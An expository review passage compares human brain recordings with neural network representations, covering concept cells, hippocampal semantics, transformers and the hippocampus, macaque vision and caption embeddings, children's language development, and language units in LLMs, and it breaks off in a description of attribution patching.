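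Context seems to have little effect on concept cells. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* reports an experiment in which participants learned and recalled stories about people and places. Of the responsive neurons, 97% kept the same response regardless of the story during learning, and 100% did during recall. Fewer than 1% of the other neurons responded to a person or place in one particular context. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found that separate groups of neurons represent an item and its context, and that their coordinated activity supports memory of the two together.

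Olah and colleagues also found specialized units in image networks. Each of their curve detectors responded to curves at a particular orientation, and together the detectors covered all orientations. Similar units appeared in several networks with different designs. Based on such cases, the researchers speculated that different networks learn analogous features, an idea they called universality.

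In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, a picture of the word "spider" and drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The researchers likened such units to the Halle Berry neuron. The comparison was an analogy, because the patients and the network saw different pictures in separate experiments. It also involved only a few striking cells and units, which are poor evidence about how the rest of either system works.

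### Single neurons during listening and speaking

In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons tuned to the meanings of ordinary words. They recorded from the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people who were awake during surgery to implant deep-brain stimulators. This area contains part of the language network and parts of several other networks. Each participant listened to about 130 sentences.

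The researchers represented each word with a static embedding of 300 numbers and grouped the words by similarity into nine domains, including actions, food, animals and names. Of 287 neurons, 48 responded differently to at least one domain than to the rest. Of these 48, 19 came from a first group of ten participants, and 16 of the 19 preferred a single domain.

These preferences were moderate, so they don't rule out mixed selectivity. On a scale where 0 means equal responses to all domains and 1 means a response to only one, the 19 neurons averaged 0.32. A neuron could respond weakly to several domains and still count as selective for one. Other neurons also carried information about meaning. A decoder using the joint activity of the selective neurons identified a new word's domain 36% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, but randomly chosen neurons gave similar results.

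Context affected these neurons more than it affects concept cells. When participants heard the same words in random order, average selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19 in the nine neurons available for this test. Across the wider population, activity differed more between "sun" and "son", which sound alike, than between "son" and "dad", which belong to the same domain of meaning. The decoder was right for 26% of the most predictable words but 10% of the least predictable ones, which is no better than guessing.

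This experiment found a weak link between neurons and word embeddings. The distance between two words' embeddings correlated at only 0.17 with the difference in the neurons' activity. The researchers also derived the nine domains from an embedding, so the main tests would have missed neurons that group words in some other way.

Cai, Kfir and colleagues studied speaking in *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models* (2026). They recorded hundreds of neurons in the frontal and temporal cortex of eight epilepsy patients while talking with them, according to NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026). Some neurons tracked parts of speech or the grammatical relations between words, while others tracked how phrases fit into a sentence. The activity came up to a second before the words, according to the hospital's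 summary, *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech*.

The summary also states that human neurons and large language models process language in similar ways, but the published abstract supports the narrower conclusion that language models helped identify what the neurons represent. Cai and colleagues found that individual neurons represented language differently from the combined electrical signal around them, so a model can match the signal from an ECoG electrode well without matching the cells beneath it.

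### Word meaning in the hippocampus

The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, is best known for its role in memory and navigation. Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, recorded hundreds of neurons there while people listened to stories. Individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories, so they resembled polysemantic units more than concept cells. Their combined activity encoded a word's meaning.

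A 2026 paper in *Nature Neuroscience* appears to be the full version of this work. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) reports in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* that it is based on ten epilepsy patients, and that their neurons' activity still reflected meaning after the researchers had accounted for speech sounds and grammar.

Franch and colleagues compared how far apart words were in the neurons' activity and in language models' embeddings. Words with similar contextual embeddings in BERT tended to produce similar activity, while words with similar static embeddings in Word2Vec tended to produce less similar activity. Jamali and colleagues had found that words with similar static embeddings tended to produce similar activity in the prefrontal cortex, so the reversal may be specific to the hippocampus.

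Even with BERT, the relation reversed among words that were very close in meaning. Franch and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus exaggerates small differences to protect them from noise. This is plausible for a structure that has to keep similar memories distinct, but they proposed it after seeing the result. If it is right, the hippocampus arranges near-synonyms differently from a language model.

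The contrast with concept cells may result from how researchers look for them. Studies of concept cells focus on neurons that respond strongly to a few pictures, while studies of stories pick up small changes across many neurons, so both kinds of response could exist. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues found highly selective cells that were active during reading. Neurons that responded to a particular noun became active again when the participant reached a pronoun that referred to it, such as "she".

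The mixing also has limits. Puffay and colleagues used the loudness of the speech, the timing of words, surprisal and GPT-2's contextual embeddings to predict the activity of hippocampal neurons in ten patients listening to podcasts. Each neuron tended to represent either sound or language. Responses to sound were brief, and responses to language came later and lasted longer.

The best case for comparing whole populations of neurons comes from four people who spoke English and Spanish. Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* describes how Xinyuan Yan and colleagues recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons in these participants during stories, reading aloud and conversation. Only a few neurons responded alike to a word and its translation. Yet across the population, the distances between the activity patterns for different concepts were much the same in both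 languages. The researchers found a similar arrangement in a multilingual version of BERT. Comparing only single cells would have missed this shared arrangement.

### Attention and the hippocampus, term by term

The hippocampus is far older than language. Rats use theirs to navigate, and it contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each fire at many spots that form a regular grid. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) showed that a modified transformer is closely related to the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM), a 2020 model of both regions.

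TEM learns to predict what it will encounter as it moves around. Suppose it starts at a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig, and finally west. It is now back where it started and should predict the cat, even if it has never gone west from the pig before. To do this, it has to learn how directions combine in any space, as well as where things are in this one.

The model keeps track of its location with a vector *g*, which it updates after each movement *a*:

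*gₜ*₊₁ = *σ*(*gₜ Wₐ*)

*Wₐ* is a table of learned weights for that movement and *σ* is a nonlinear function. To store what it meets, TEM multiplies every entry of the location vector by every entry of a vector *x* for the observation. The products form a memory, *p*. To recall something, it compares a query *q* with all its earlier memories and adds them up in proportion to how well they match:

*p*(recalled) = Σ *τ* (*q · p_τ*) *p_τ*

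Because each memory is a product of location and observation, a query about a location matches a memory to the extent that the two locations match. Whittington and colleagues simplified the model by taking a single step of recall, leaving out its nonlinear function and treating some scaling factors as a constant *α*. The recalled observation is then

*x*(recalled) = *α* Σ *τ* (*gₜ · g_τ*) *x_τ*

An attention head also produces a weighted sum of earlier items, with weights that depend on how well two vectors match.

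| Transformer | TEM | Proposed counterpart in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Position vector | Location vector *g* | Grid cells and similar cells in the medial entorhinal cortex |
| Query | Present location | The same cells, active now |
| Keys | Earlier locations | Stored links to those cells |
| Values | Earlier observations | Stored links to sensory cells in the lateral entorhinal cortex |
| Attention weights | Match between present and earlier locations | Memory neurons in the hippocampus, which resemble place cells |
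| Weighted sum of values | Recalled observation | Sensory activity that the hippocampus reinstates |

The main remaining difference is that a transformer's attention weights grow exponentially with the match score, while simplified TEM uses the scores directly. If three earlier locations match the present one with scores of 4, 1 and 0, the best match gets 80% of the total weight in simplified TEM and about 94% in a transformer.

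Whittington and colleagues then built a transformer on this pattern. Its queries and keys depend only on position, its values depend only on observations, and it updates its position vectors with each movement, as TEM does. After training, many entries of the position vectors behaved like grid cells. The units that compute the attention weights were each active in one small area, like place cells, and these areas changed at random in a new environment. Real place cells do not change entirely at random, and the researchers suggested that a second group of hippocampal cells could account for this.

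The result is a mathematical relation between two models, together with a resemblance to published recordings from rodents. Whittington and colleagues base their claim on the mathematics, and state that similar-looking cells alone would not justify it. The relation's relevance to the brain depends on how accurately TEM describes the brain. The relation also does not cover ordinary language models such as GPT-2, whose queries and keys depend on words as well as positions, and whose position vectors are the same for every text. The researchers propose that, in language, grammar could take the place of a spatial map, but they did not test this.

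People with severe damage to the hippocampus can still talk and understand speech, as Whittington and colleagues acknowledge, so if the brain uses something like attention for language, it probably does so in the cortex too. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise describes the resemblance between transformers and the hippocampus as functional, not anatomical. Neuroscientists have proposed several ways living tissue could carry out attention, including rapid changes in synapses and circuits of neurons and astrocytes, a type of supporting cell. In *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, Neuroskeptic (2026) lists four such proposals and calls that remarkably few.

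The transformer's relation to TEM still weakens the argument from different origins. Engineers developed the transformer for machine translation but arrived at an operation that neuroscientists had reason to attribute to the hippocampus, a brain structure older than speech.

### Attention weights and recorded neurons

Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, tested the connection in people listening to podcasts. Neurons in the hippocampus carried information about a word's position in its clause. Their response to a word resembled a weighted sum of the embeddings of that word and its context words. The weights correlated with a language model's attention weights for the same words. Unlike the relation to TEM, this parallel comes from direct measurements of human neurons.

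According to *Open reviews*, Nastase generally believes the results but doubts that the analysis rules out a simpler explanation. Relations between nearby words could produce this pattern even if the brain does not combine the words, as with the apparent signs of prediction before a word begins. Katlowitz and colleagues found a similar relation with words the listener had not yet heard, as this explanation predicts. They also tested significance by shuffling the words, which destroys the relation between neighbours and makes the real data appear significant too easily. Some of the effects were small.

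The match with attention weights is harder to dismiss, but it shows at most that the same earlier words influence both the neurons and the model. A brain could weight those words without computing anything like queries and keys. In a separate experiment, Katlowitz (2025) found that hippocampal neurons carried information about meaning and grammar even in patients under general anaesthesia. A match between such neurons and a language model is therefore weak evidence that they share anything like conscious understanding.

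### How a Claude model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) also draws a comparison with place cells, in a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to compute how many characters are already on the line. In one example, the line has 42 of the 50 characters allowed and the next word needs ten, so the model should predict a line break.

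In a dictionary of 10 million features, researchers found ten that follow the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate the position more precisely. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells on a straight track and to curve detectors, which cover the range of orientations in the same overlapping way. They compare the features' widening ranges to the brain's less precise representation of larger numbers. The ten features trace a single twisting curve in the model's activation space. When the researchers averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among those averages.

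The model uses this curve to detect the end of a line. A similar curve represents the line's width, which the model infers from earlier lines. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest when the line is nearly full. Several heads cover different distances from the end of the line, because a single head's output would be about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The researchers compare the resulting features to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall. Later layers combine the space left with the length of the likely next word.

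Experiments on the model support this account. Removing the dimensions that hold the character count had a large effect only where a line break came next. Replacing the vector for one count with the vector for another changed whether the model predicted a break. The researchers also produced something like a visual illusion by inserting "@@", which marks positions in lists of changes to computer code. The inserted characters drew the model's attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction.

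The evidence for the mechanism is strong, but the likeness to the brain is an analogy. Gurnee and colleagues did not compare the features with recordings of place cells or boundary cells, and they call the parallels suggestive and imperfect.

Not all models or tasks produce such features. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, by Bassi and Tomar, examines four other ordered quantities, such as the depth of nested brackets, in Gemma 2 and Qwen3. They found place-cell-like features where a model could compute the quantity from the current token, but not where it had to combine information from different positions. The original case doesn't fit this pattern well, because a model has to add up the character count along the line.

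T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the counting study with models that anyone can download. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 have features tuned to particular positions, including one in Llama that peaks near the 62nd character. A linear regression on a single layer's activations explained 87% of the variance in position for Gemma 2, 79% for Llama 3.1 and 36% for GPT-2. GPT-2 XL predicted 20% of line breaks correctly, compared with 64% for a Pythia model about a quarter of its size, so T-Tech suspects that the training text matters more than size. Because GPT-2 encodes position weakly, its success at predicting brain activity probably doesn't depend on place-cell-like features.

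## Brains without language in monkeys and young children

In nearly all the experiments so far, both the people and the models had learned a language, and their representations might match only for that reason. If so, the match should disappear in monkeys, which have no language, and be weaker in young children, who are still learning one. Studying these two groups is therefore the most direct way to test where the similarity comes from.

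A macaque can't follow a story, so experimenters show it a photograph and give the language model only a written caption of the photograph. If the caption's embedding predicts activity in the animal's visual cortex, the caption must contain some of the information that the animal's brain takes from the picture.

### Captions and the human visual cortex

Researchers first developed the method with people. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used fMRI recordings of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes over 30 to 40 sessions. Five other people had described each photograph in a sentence. The researchers ran these captions through MPNet, a transformer adapted to turn each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and averaged the five vectors for each photograph.

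The averaged vectors predicted activity across the higher visual areas, both with an encoding model and with representational similarity analysis. The encoding model also made sensible predictions for sentences that described no photograph in the experiment. It predicted more activity in areas known to respond to faces and bodies for sentences like "Man with a beard smiling at the camera", and more in areas known to respond to places for descriptions of landscapes.

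To test which information in the captions mattered, Doerig and colleagues gave MPNet only the nouns, only the verbs, or a list of the objects in the picture. They also embedded each word separately and averaged the results. The full captions matched brain activity better than all of these in every region, except that the nouns did about as well in the early visual cortex. Word order hardly mattered, because the vectors for scrambled captions correlated at 0.91 with those for the originals. Syntax therefore did not produce the match. But the captions were simple, and anyone can work out what "road a dirt car driving is a on" means, so this test provides little evidence about sentences whose meaning depends on their grammar.

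McMahon, Conwell and colleagues (2024), in *Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes*, studied visual cortex responses to three-second videos of people's actions. In the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, nouns alone predicted activity well, but verbs alone did not. In the lateral visual cortex, on the side of the brain, verbs and nouns predicted activity about equally well, and removing only the verbs reduced prediction accuracy more than removing only the nouns. The ventral areas seem to match language models mainly because both represent which things are in a scene, while the lateral areas also reflect what those things are doing.

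Doerig and colleagues then trained image networks to produce a caption's embedding from the photograph, whereas Yamins and colleagues had predicted the responses of monkey neurons with networks optimised to recognise objects. Identical networks trained to name the objects in the same 48,000 photographs matched the higher visual areas less well. The caption-trained networks also did better than nearly all of 13 well-known vision models, each of which had learned from more than a million images. Comparing the amounts of training data is a little unfair, since the caption embeddings came from MPNet, which had already learned from a great deal of text. But the caption-trained networks also matched the brain better than the embeddings they were trained to produce, presumably because they kept visual details that the captions leave out.

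These results might still depend on the participants' knowledge of language. Participants had to say whether they had seen each photograph before, and Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have been describing the scenes to themselves. The researchers suggest that the embeddings might also predict brain activity in macaques, which cannot describe scenes in words.

### The same photographs shown to macaques

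Some researchers had taken the success of caption embeddings in predicting visual brain responses as a sign that language has reshaped human vision. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for checking this explanation, which they call the "monkey razor". If the explanation is right, the embeddings should not predict responses in monkeys.

They used 1,000 of the photographs. The human data were fMRI recordings of four of the eight people. The macaque data came from electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex of five animals and in V1, the first visual area, of a sixth. The monkeys typically saw each photograph 19 to 40 times, for 150 milliseconds each time. Conwell and colleagues tested 13 networks trained on images alone, 16 language models, and 10 networks trained to match images with text. They fitted a regression on 500 photographs and correlated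 its predictions with the recorded responses to the other 500. Because the photographs were unrelated and each response was an average over repeated viewings, the kind of leak that inflated scores for shuffled passages is unlikely here.

| Recordings | Image-only networks | Language models, from captions | Networks trained on images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human higher visual areas | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
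| Macaque inferior temporal cortex | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Human early visual areas | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

The language models predicted activity in the higher visual areas about equally well in people and macaques. They did much worse in the early visual areas, which respond to edges and contrast that captions seldom mention, so the regression could not fit just any brain activity. The models that worked best for people also tended to work best for macaques, with a rank correlation of 0.64.

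Image-only networks led language models by 0.10 in macaques and by 0.03 in people. Language could have narrowed the gap in people, but so could several other differences. For example, fMRI is slow enough to include later stages of processing, and the monkeys had seen far fewer kinds of scene.

Conwell's group tested in two ways whether language explains what is special about the human responses. In *Is visual cortex really “language-aligned”?*, Conwell, MacMahon and colleagues (2024) used the macaque recordings to predict the human ones, with a correlation of 0.25, and then tried to predict what was left over. The best image-only network scored 0.187 on this remainder, and the best language model scored 0.095. In the 2025 analysis, Conwell and colleagues predicted the human responses from the macaque recordings, an image-only network and a language model together, and divided up the variance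 the three explained. About 67% was shared by the macaque recordings and at least one of the models. The image-only network alone accounted for 18.4%, and the language model alone for 14.6%.

They argue that if language made the difference between the species, the language model's own share should have been the larger one. This weakens the case for language, but the comparison doesn't show that the 14.6% is unrelated to language, and the same analysis run in reverse, with the macaque responses as the target, gave the language model almost no share of its own. The macaque figures also come from only 394 recording sites, so some of what looks uniquely human may be present in parts of the macaque brain without electrodes.

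Separate evidence suggests that people and monkeys group things differently. *Visual Categorization* describes an experiment in which both species sorted images by rules such as animate versus inanimate or large versus small. The monkeys' pattern of success was closest to that of networks trained on images alone, while the human pattern was closest to that of networks trained to match images with language. Language may therefore affect how people use what they see, even if most of the structure in the higher visual areas doesn't depend on it.

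### What a caption shares with a monkey's brain

The match in macaques shows that text contains structure that a brain without language also encodes. Of the four kinds of similarity, this is similarity of representations. The experiment doesn't support a shared order of processing, because the monkeys were viewing images while the language models processed captions. The shared structure may be fairly simple. In people, nouns alone predict responses well in the ventral visual system, which includes the inferior temporal cortex, so the match could consist largely of which things are in the picture. Conwell and colleagues gave the language models only whole captions, so their experiment can't confirm this for macaques.

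The choice of language model matters too. The version of MPNet that Doerig and colleagues used had extra training to give similar vectors to different captions of the same photograph, and some of those captions came from the collection that supplied the experiment's photographs. It had never received an image, but it had learned which sentences people write about the same image. The best language model for the human visual areas in Conwell and colleagues' study was another sentence model built on MPNet.

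Models that only predict the next word gave different results. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, compared 14 such models, including versions of Llama and Gemma, with the same human recordings. The models matched an area on the side of the brain that responds to people, animals and movement, and did so better than vision models. In the early and ventral visual areas the match was close to zero or negative, which means that scenes the brain treats as different often had similar vectors. The researchers suspect that training on sentence similarity brings a language model's arrangement of scenes closer to that of the ventral areas.

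Part of the disagreement could come from the methods. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla used representational similarity analysis, which is a stricter test because it compares overall arrangement, while the macaque comparison used encoding models. A next-word model might contain the relevant information about objects without arranging scenes mainly by it. Still, the results for sentence models may not hold for GPT-2, so they would need to be tested there.

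### The platonic representation hypothesis

One explanation for the match between text and a monkey's visual cortex is that both reflect the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, regardless of their design or the kind of data they learn from. The title refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In their analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough network should be able to infer the reality that produced them.

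This is a bolder form of the reply that hard problems have few good solutions. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* explains, the reasoning is that each new task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that has to do many tasks. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly.

Huh and colleagues also analyse an idealised network that learns which things occur together. The similarity it gives to two things *a* and *b* is, apart from a constant,

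log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ]

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together, and P(*a*) and P(*b*) are their separate probabilities. If dogs and leads occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4. A network trained on photographs and a network trained on text should both arrive at this value, provided that photographs and text record the world equally faithfully. That is a strong condition, because writers tend to leave out whatever is obvious, such as the colour of a banana.

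To test the hypothesis on real networks, Huh and colleagues gave photographs to vision models and their captions to language models, then checked whether the two kinds of model place the same items close together. For each item *i*, let *Aᵢ* be its *k* nearest neighbours in one model and *Bᵢ* its *k* nearest neighbours in the other. The score for *n* items is the average share of neighbours in common:

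score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*Aᵢ* ∩ *Bᵢ*| / *k*

This invented example has five scenes, and *k* is 2. The vision model gives more weight to the background, and the language model to the animal.

| Scene | Two nearest in the vision model | Two nearest in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | Surfer, empty beach | Dog on a sofa, surfer | 0.5 |
| Dog on a sofa | Cat on a sofa, empty beach | Dog on a beach, cat on a sofa | 0.5 |
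| Cat on a sofa | Dog on a sofa, empty beach | Dog on a sofa, dog on a beach | 0.5 |
| Surfer | Dog on a beach, empty beach | Empty beach, dog on a beach | 1 |
| Empty beach | Surfer, dog on a beach | Surfer, dog on a beach | 1 |

The score is 0.7, but two models with nothing in common would score 0.5 on average, because each scene has only four possible neighbours. With more items, the chance level falls. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of images and captions and the ten nearest neighbours, for which chance is about 0.01.

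Language models that predicted text better had higher scores, but the highest was 0.16. At that score, an image and its caption shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours on average, about 16 times as many as expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

### Re-tests of the hypothesis

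*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with larger sets of images, up to about a million. The link between a language model's ability and its score weakened as the set grew. This could be because coarse agreement is enough to score well on a small set. If a small set contains ten photographs of dogs, any two models that recognise dogs will agree on their neighbours. In a set of a million, the ten nearest neighbours of one dog may all be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, and captions rarely give that much detail.

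The score is also a weaker test than the hypothesis requires. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), it depends only on which items are neighbours, not on how far apart they are, whereas in the idealised analysis the distances should agree too. Suppose a cat is 1 unit from a dog in both models, while a lorry is 2 units away in one and 50 in the other. The order of the neighbours is the same in both models despite this difference. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that the pattern of relations between items converges, both among close neighbours and across the whole set, but that the trend towards greater agreement in more capable models weakens when the distances must also agree. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that four studies using different criteria reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

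Two models could also converge for reasons other than learning about the same world. Conwell and colleagues note that vision models and language models both learn from the internet, so their training data overlap. People also choose what to photograph and what to mention in captions. Macaques and humans inherited much of their visual system from a common ancestor. If that system makes animals, faces and food stand out, people will write about them, and a language model will learn to separate these categories as a macaque's brain does.

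An experiment on human judgements fits either account. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people judged the similarity of scenes in much the same way whether they worked from pictures or from sentences. The two sets of judgements also predicted activity in much the same visual areas of other people's brains, with correlations of up to 0.363 for pictures and 0.353 for sentences. A written description evidently preserves much of what people use to compare scenes. But humans made all the judgements and wrote all the sentences, so the similarity between the two sets could come from either the world or the human visual system. The macaque study has the same limitation. Separating the two explanations would require an animal with a very different visual system, or perhaps one with none of the same priorities.

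Huh and colleagues mention brains only briefly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* looked for a link in 25 fMRI studies, on the premise that whatever brings models closer to reality should also bring them closer to brains. Several studies found that larger models match brains better, but when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Training on a wide range of instructions improved the match by 6% on average in one study of 25 models, while another found no significant benefit after accounting for size. The review counts this mixed evidence as support for the hypothesis, but it would be fairer to call it compatible with the hypothesis.

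### Recordings from inside children's brains

The macaque results concern vision, which is older than language. To see how a brain comes to represent language, researchers have to record from children. In *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain*, Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues (2025) recorded from 46 French-speaking epilepsy patients aged 2 to 46, who had electrodes deep inside their brains. The patients listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* for about 40 minutes on average. The team analysed more than 7,400 electrodes. Even the youngest patients had some language, so the study tests brains with little language rather than none.

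Evanson and colleagues divided the patients into groups aged 2 to 5, 6 to 11, and 12 and over. They looked for information about phonetic and word-level features in the brain activity. Phonetic features describe how the mouth produces a speech sound, such as whether it is nasal. The word-level features were a word's frequency in the language and its part of speech.

A decoder could recover phonetic features about equally well at all ages. Word-level features were significantly weaker in the youngest group than in either of the older groups, which did not differ from each other. The brain regions involved also changed with age. Children under 6 had clear representations of language in the superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex, but the researchers could not detect any in the frontal language areas, the front of the temporal lobe or the lower parietal lobe.

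They then compared the recordings with two models, each before and after training. Wav2vec 2.0 had been trained on 53,000 hours of speech audio, and Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. Untrained versions again predicted some brain activity, and training improved the predictions in every age group. The researchers also decoded the models' activations from the brain recordings. For wav2vec 2.0, the results did not clearly change with age. For Llama 3.1, decoding worked better in the two older groups, and training the model improved it more in those groups. The features Llama 3.1 learns from text are therefore easier to find in the brains of older children and adults than in those of the youngest children.

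This change with age suggests that part of the similarity between brains and text models in language arises as a child learns words. The change would be hard to explain if the two were alike only because both reflect the same world, or because of a structure the brain has from birth. Macaques, by contrast, have the similarity in higher visual areas without knowing any words.

Evanson and colleagues go further and describe a partly shared course of development in brains and models, but for the model they compare only an untrained version with a fully trained one. They also state in their abstract that the learned representations can be identified only in adults, which is too strong, because children aged 6 to 11 showed the same effect. The model learned from far more language than any child does.

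The differences between age groups are also statistically weak, with several *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.05. The patients had severe epilepsy, which may have affected how their brains developed. A three-year-old may not know many of the words in *The Little Prince*, or may stop listening. The similar results for phonetic features are evidence against a general lack of attention, although a child can hear speech sounds without following the story.

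Several things also change together as children get older, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Older children have heard more language, and their frontal and parietal areas have had longer to mature. The first two groups divide at about age 6, when children learn to read, so the better match with a model trained on text could partly reflect literacy. Comparing readers and non-readers of the same age would show how much literacy contributes.

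## Whether models divide language and reasoning among separate units, as brains do

Brains handle language and several kinds of reasoning in separate networks. Brains and transformers have different origins, which gives no reason to expect the same separation in a transformer. Researchers have looked for it with the test neuroscientists use on brains, and with methods that need access to every unit in the model.

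### A language localizer for models

The localizer contrasts a person's responses to sentences and to strings of non-words. Reading either involves looking at letters and paying attention, so subtracting one response from the other removes most of what vision and attention contribute. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave the same kind of material to language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They treated each entry in the vector that a layer passes on as a unit, and scored it with a *t*-test:

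*t* = (*m*ₛ − *m*ₙ) / √(*v*ₛ/240 + *v*ₙ/240)

Here *m*ₛ and *v*ₛ are the mean and variance of the unit's activation for sentences, and *m*ₙ and *v*ₙ are those for non-words. The 1% of units with the highest *t* became the model's language units. A Llama 3 model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units, so about 1,311 of them are language units.

The researchers then ablated these units by setting their activations to zero. An intact Mistral model continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Removing the same number of randomly chosen units left the continuation unchanged. Across ten models, ablating just 0.125% of units clearly lowered scores on three collections of language tests.

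The language units also responded to new material much as the brain's language network does. They responded most strongly to sentences, less to scrambled words and to nonsense sentences with real grammar, and least to scrambled non-words. They also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences. A small set of language units predicted activity in the human language network better than an equally small random set of units did.

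Results for reasoning were mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units like those of the multiple demand network, brain areas that respond to many kinds of difficult tasks, by comparing responses to hard and easy arithmetic. To find units like those of the theory of mind network, which people use to think about others' thoughts, they compared responses to ten stories about false beliefs with responses to ten about outdated photographs or maps. Disabling the units they found had the expected effect in only three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for false beliefs.

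Their largest model had 13 billion weights, and perhaps only larger models have specialised reasoning units. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 16 models with up to 90 billion weights, and the results were no better. Ablating the selected units did no more harm than ablating random ones. On one set of mathematics problems, ablating the least active units did the most damage. Ablating units chosen with the arithmetic contrast even harmed performance on false-belief tests more than ablating units chosen with the belief contrast. These failures may come from the small and narrow sets of stories and sums, so they do not show that models lack specialised reasoning units.

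### Doubts about the language units

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) also question the language result. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and just rounding their values can ruin a model's output. If a localizer picked out these units, it would seem to have found a language network when it had found parts that the model needs for everything. Setting activations to zero is also a problem, because units are seldom at zero in normal use and later layers may fail on such unfamiliar input.

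The *t*-test gives some protection, since multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 does not change its *t*. But AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot do any task given in words, whereas people with severe aphasia can often still do arithmetic. The ablations therefore show that the units are necessary for language, but not that a model can reason without them.

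### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead. A circuit is the smallest set of connections between a model's components that is enough to do a task. To test a circuit, researchers give the model a prompt but replace the signals on all connections outside the circuit with those from an altered prompt that needs a different answer. If the model still answers the original prompt correctly, the circuit is sufficient.

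Researchers found circuits that preserved at least 85% of performance in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Five others tested its use, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of which object is in which box.

The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two circuits for form and 0.11 between a circuit for form and one for use. This small difference is weak evidence for a single language region. Most of the connections shared by all the circuits ran between feed-forward steps, and every feed-forward step in the model took part in every circuit.

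Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they used one task's circuit to do another task. On a scale where 1 is the full model's performance, the median score was 0.11 when both were tasks of form and 0.14 when both were tasks of use. When the tasks came from different groups, it was only 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which group supplied the circuit. They consider this measure at least as important as overlap, because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most. But even between two tasks of form, a circuit typically recovered only about a tenth of the full model's performance.

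Their five tasks on linguistic form were varied, from pronouns to the plurals of invented words. More closely related tasks may share more units, since *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that several kinds of grammatical agreement use the same ones.

### Attribution patching

The largest comparison so far is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). It tests six models from four families, with between 24 and 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, four abilities that each depend on a different network in the human brain.

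The largest of these models has about 2.5 million feed-forward units. Ablating them one at a time would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the effects with a method called attribution patching. It works as follows for one pair of prompts:

1. Choose two prompts that differ slightly and need different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is".
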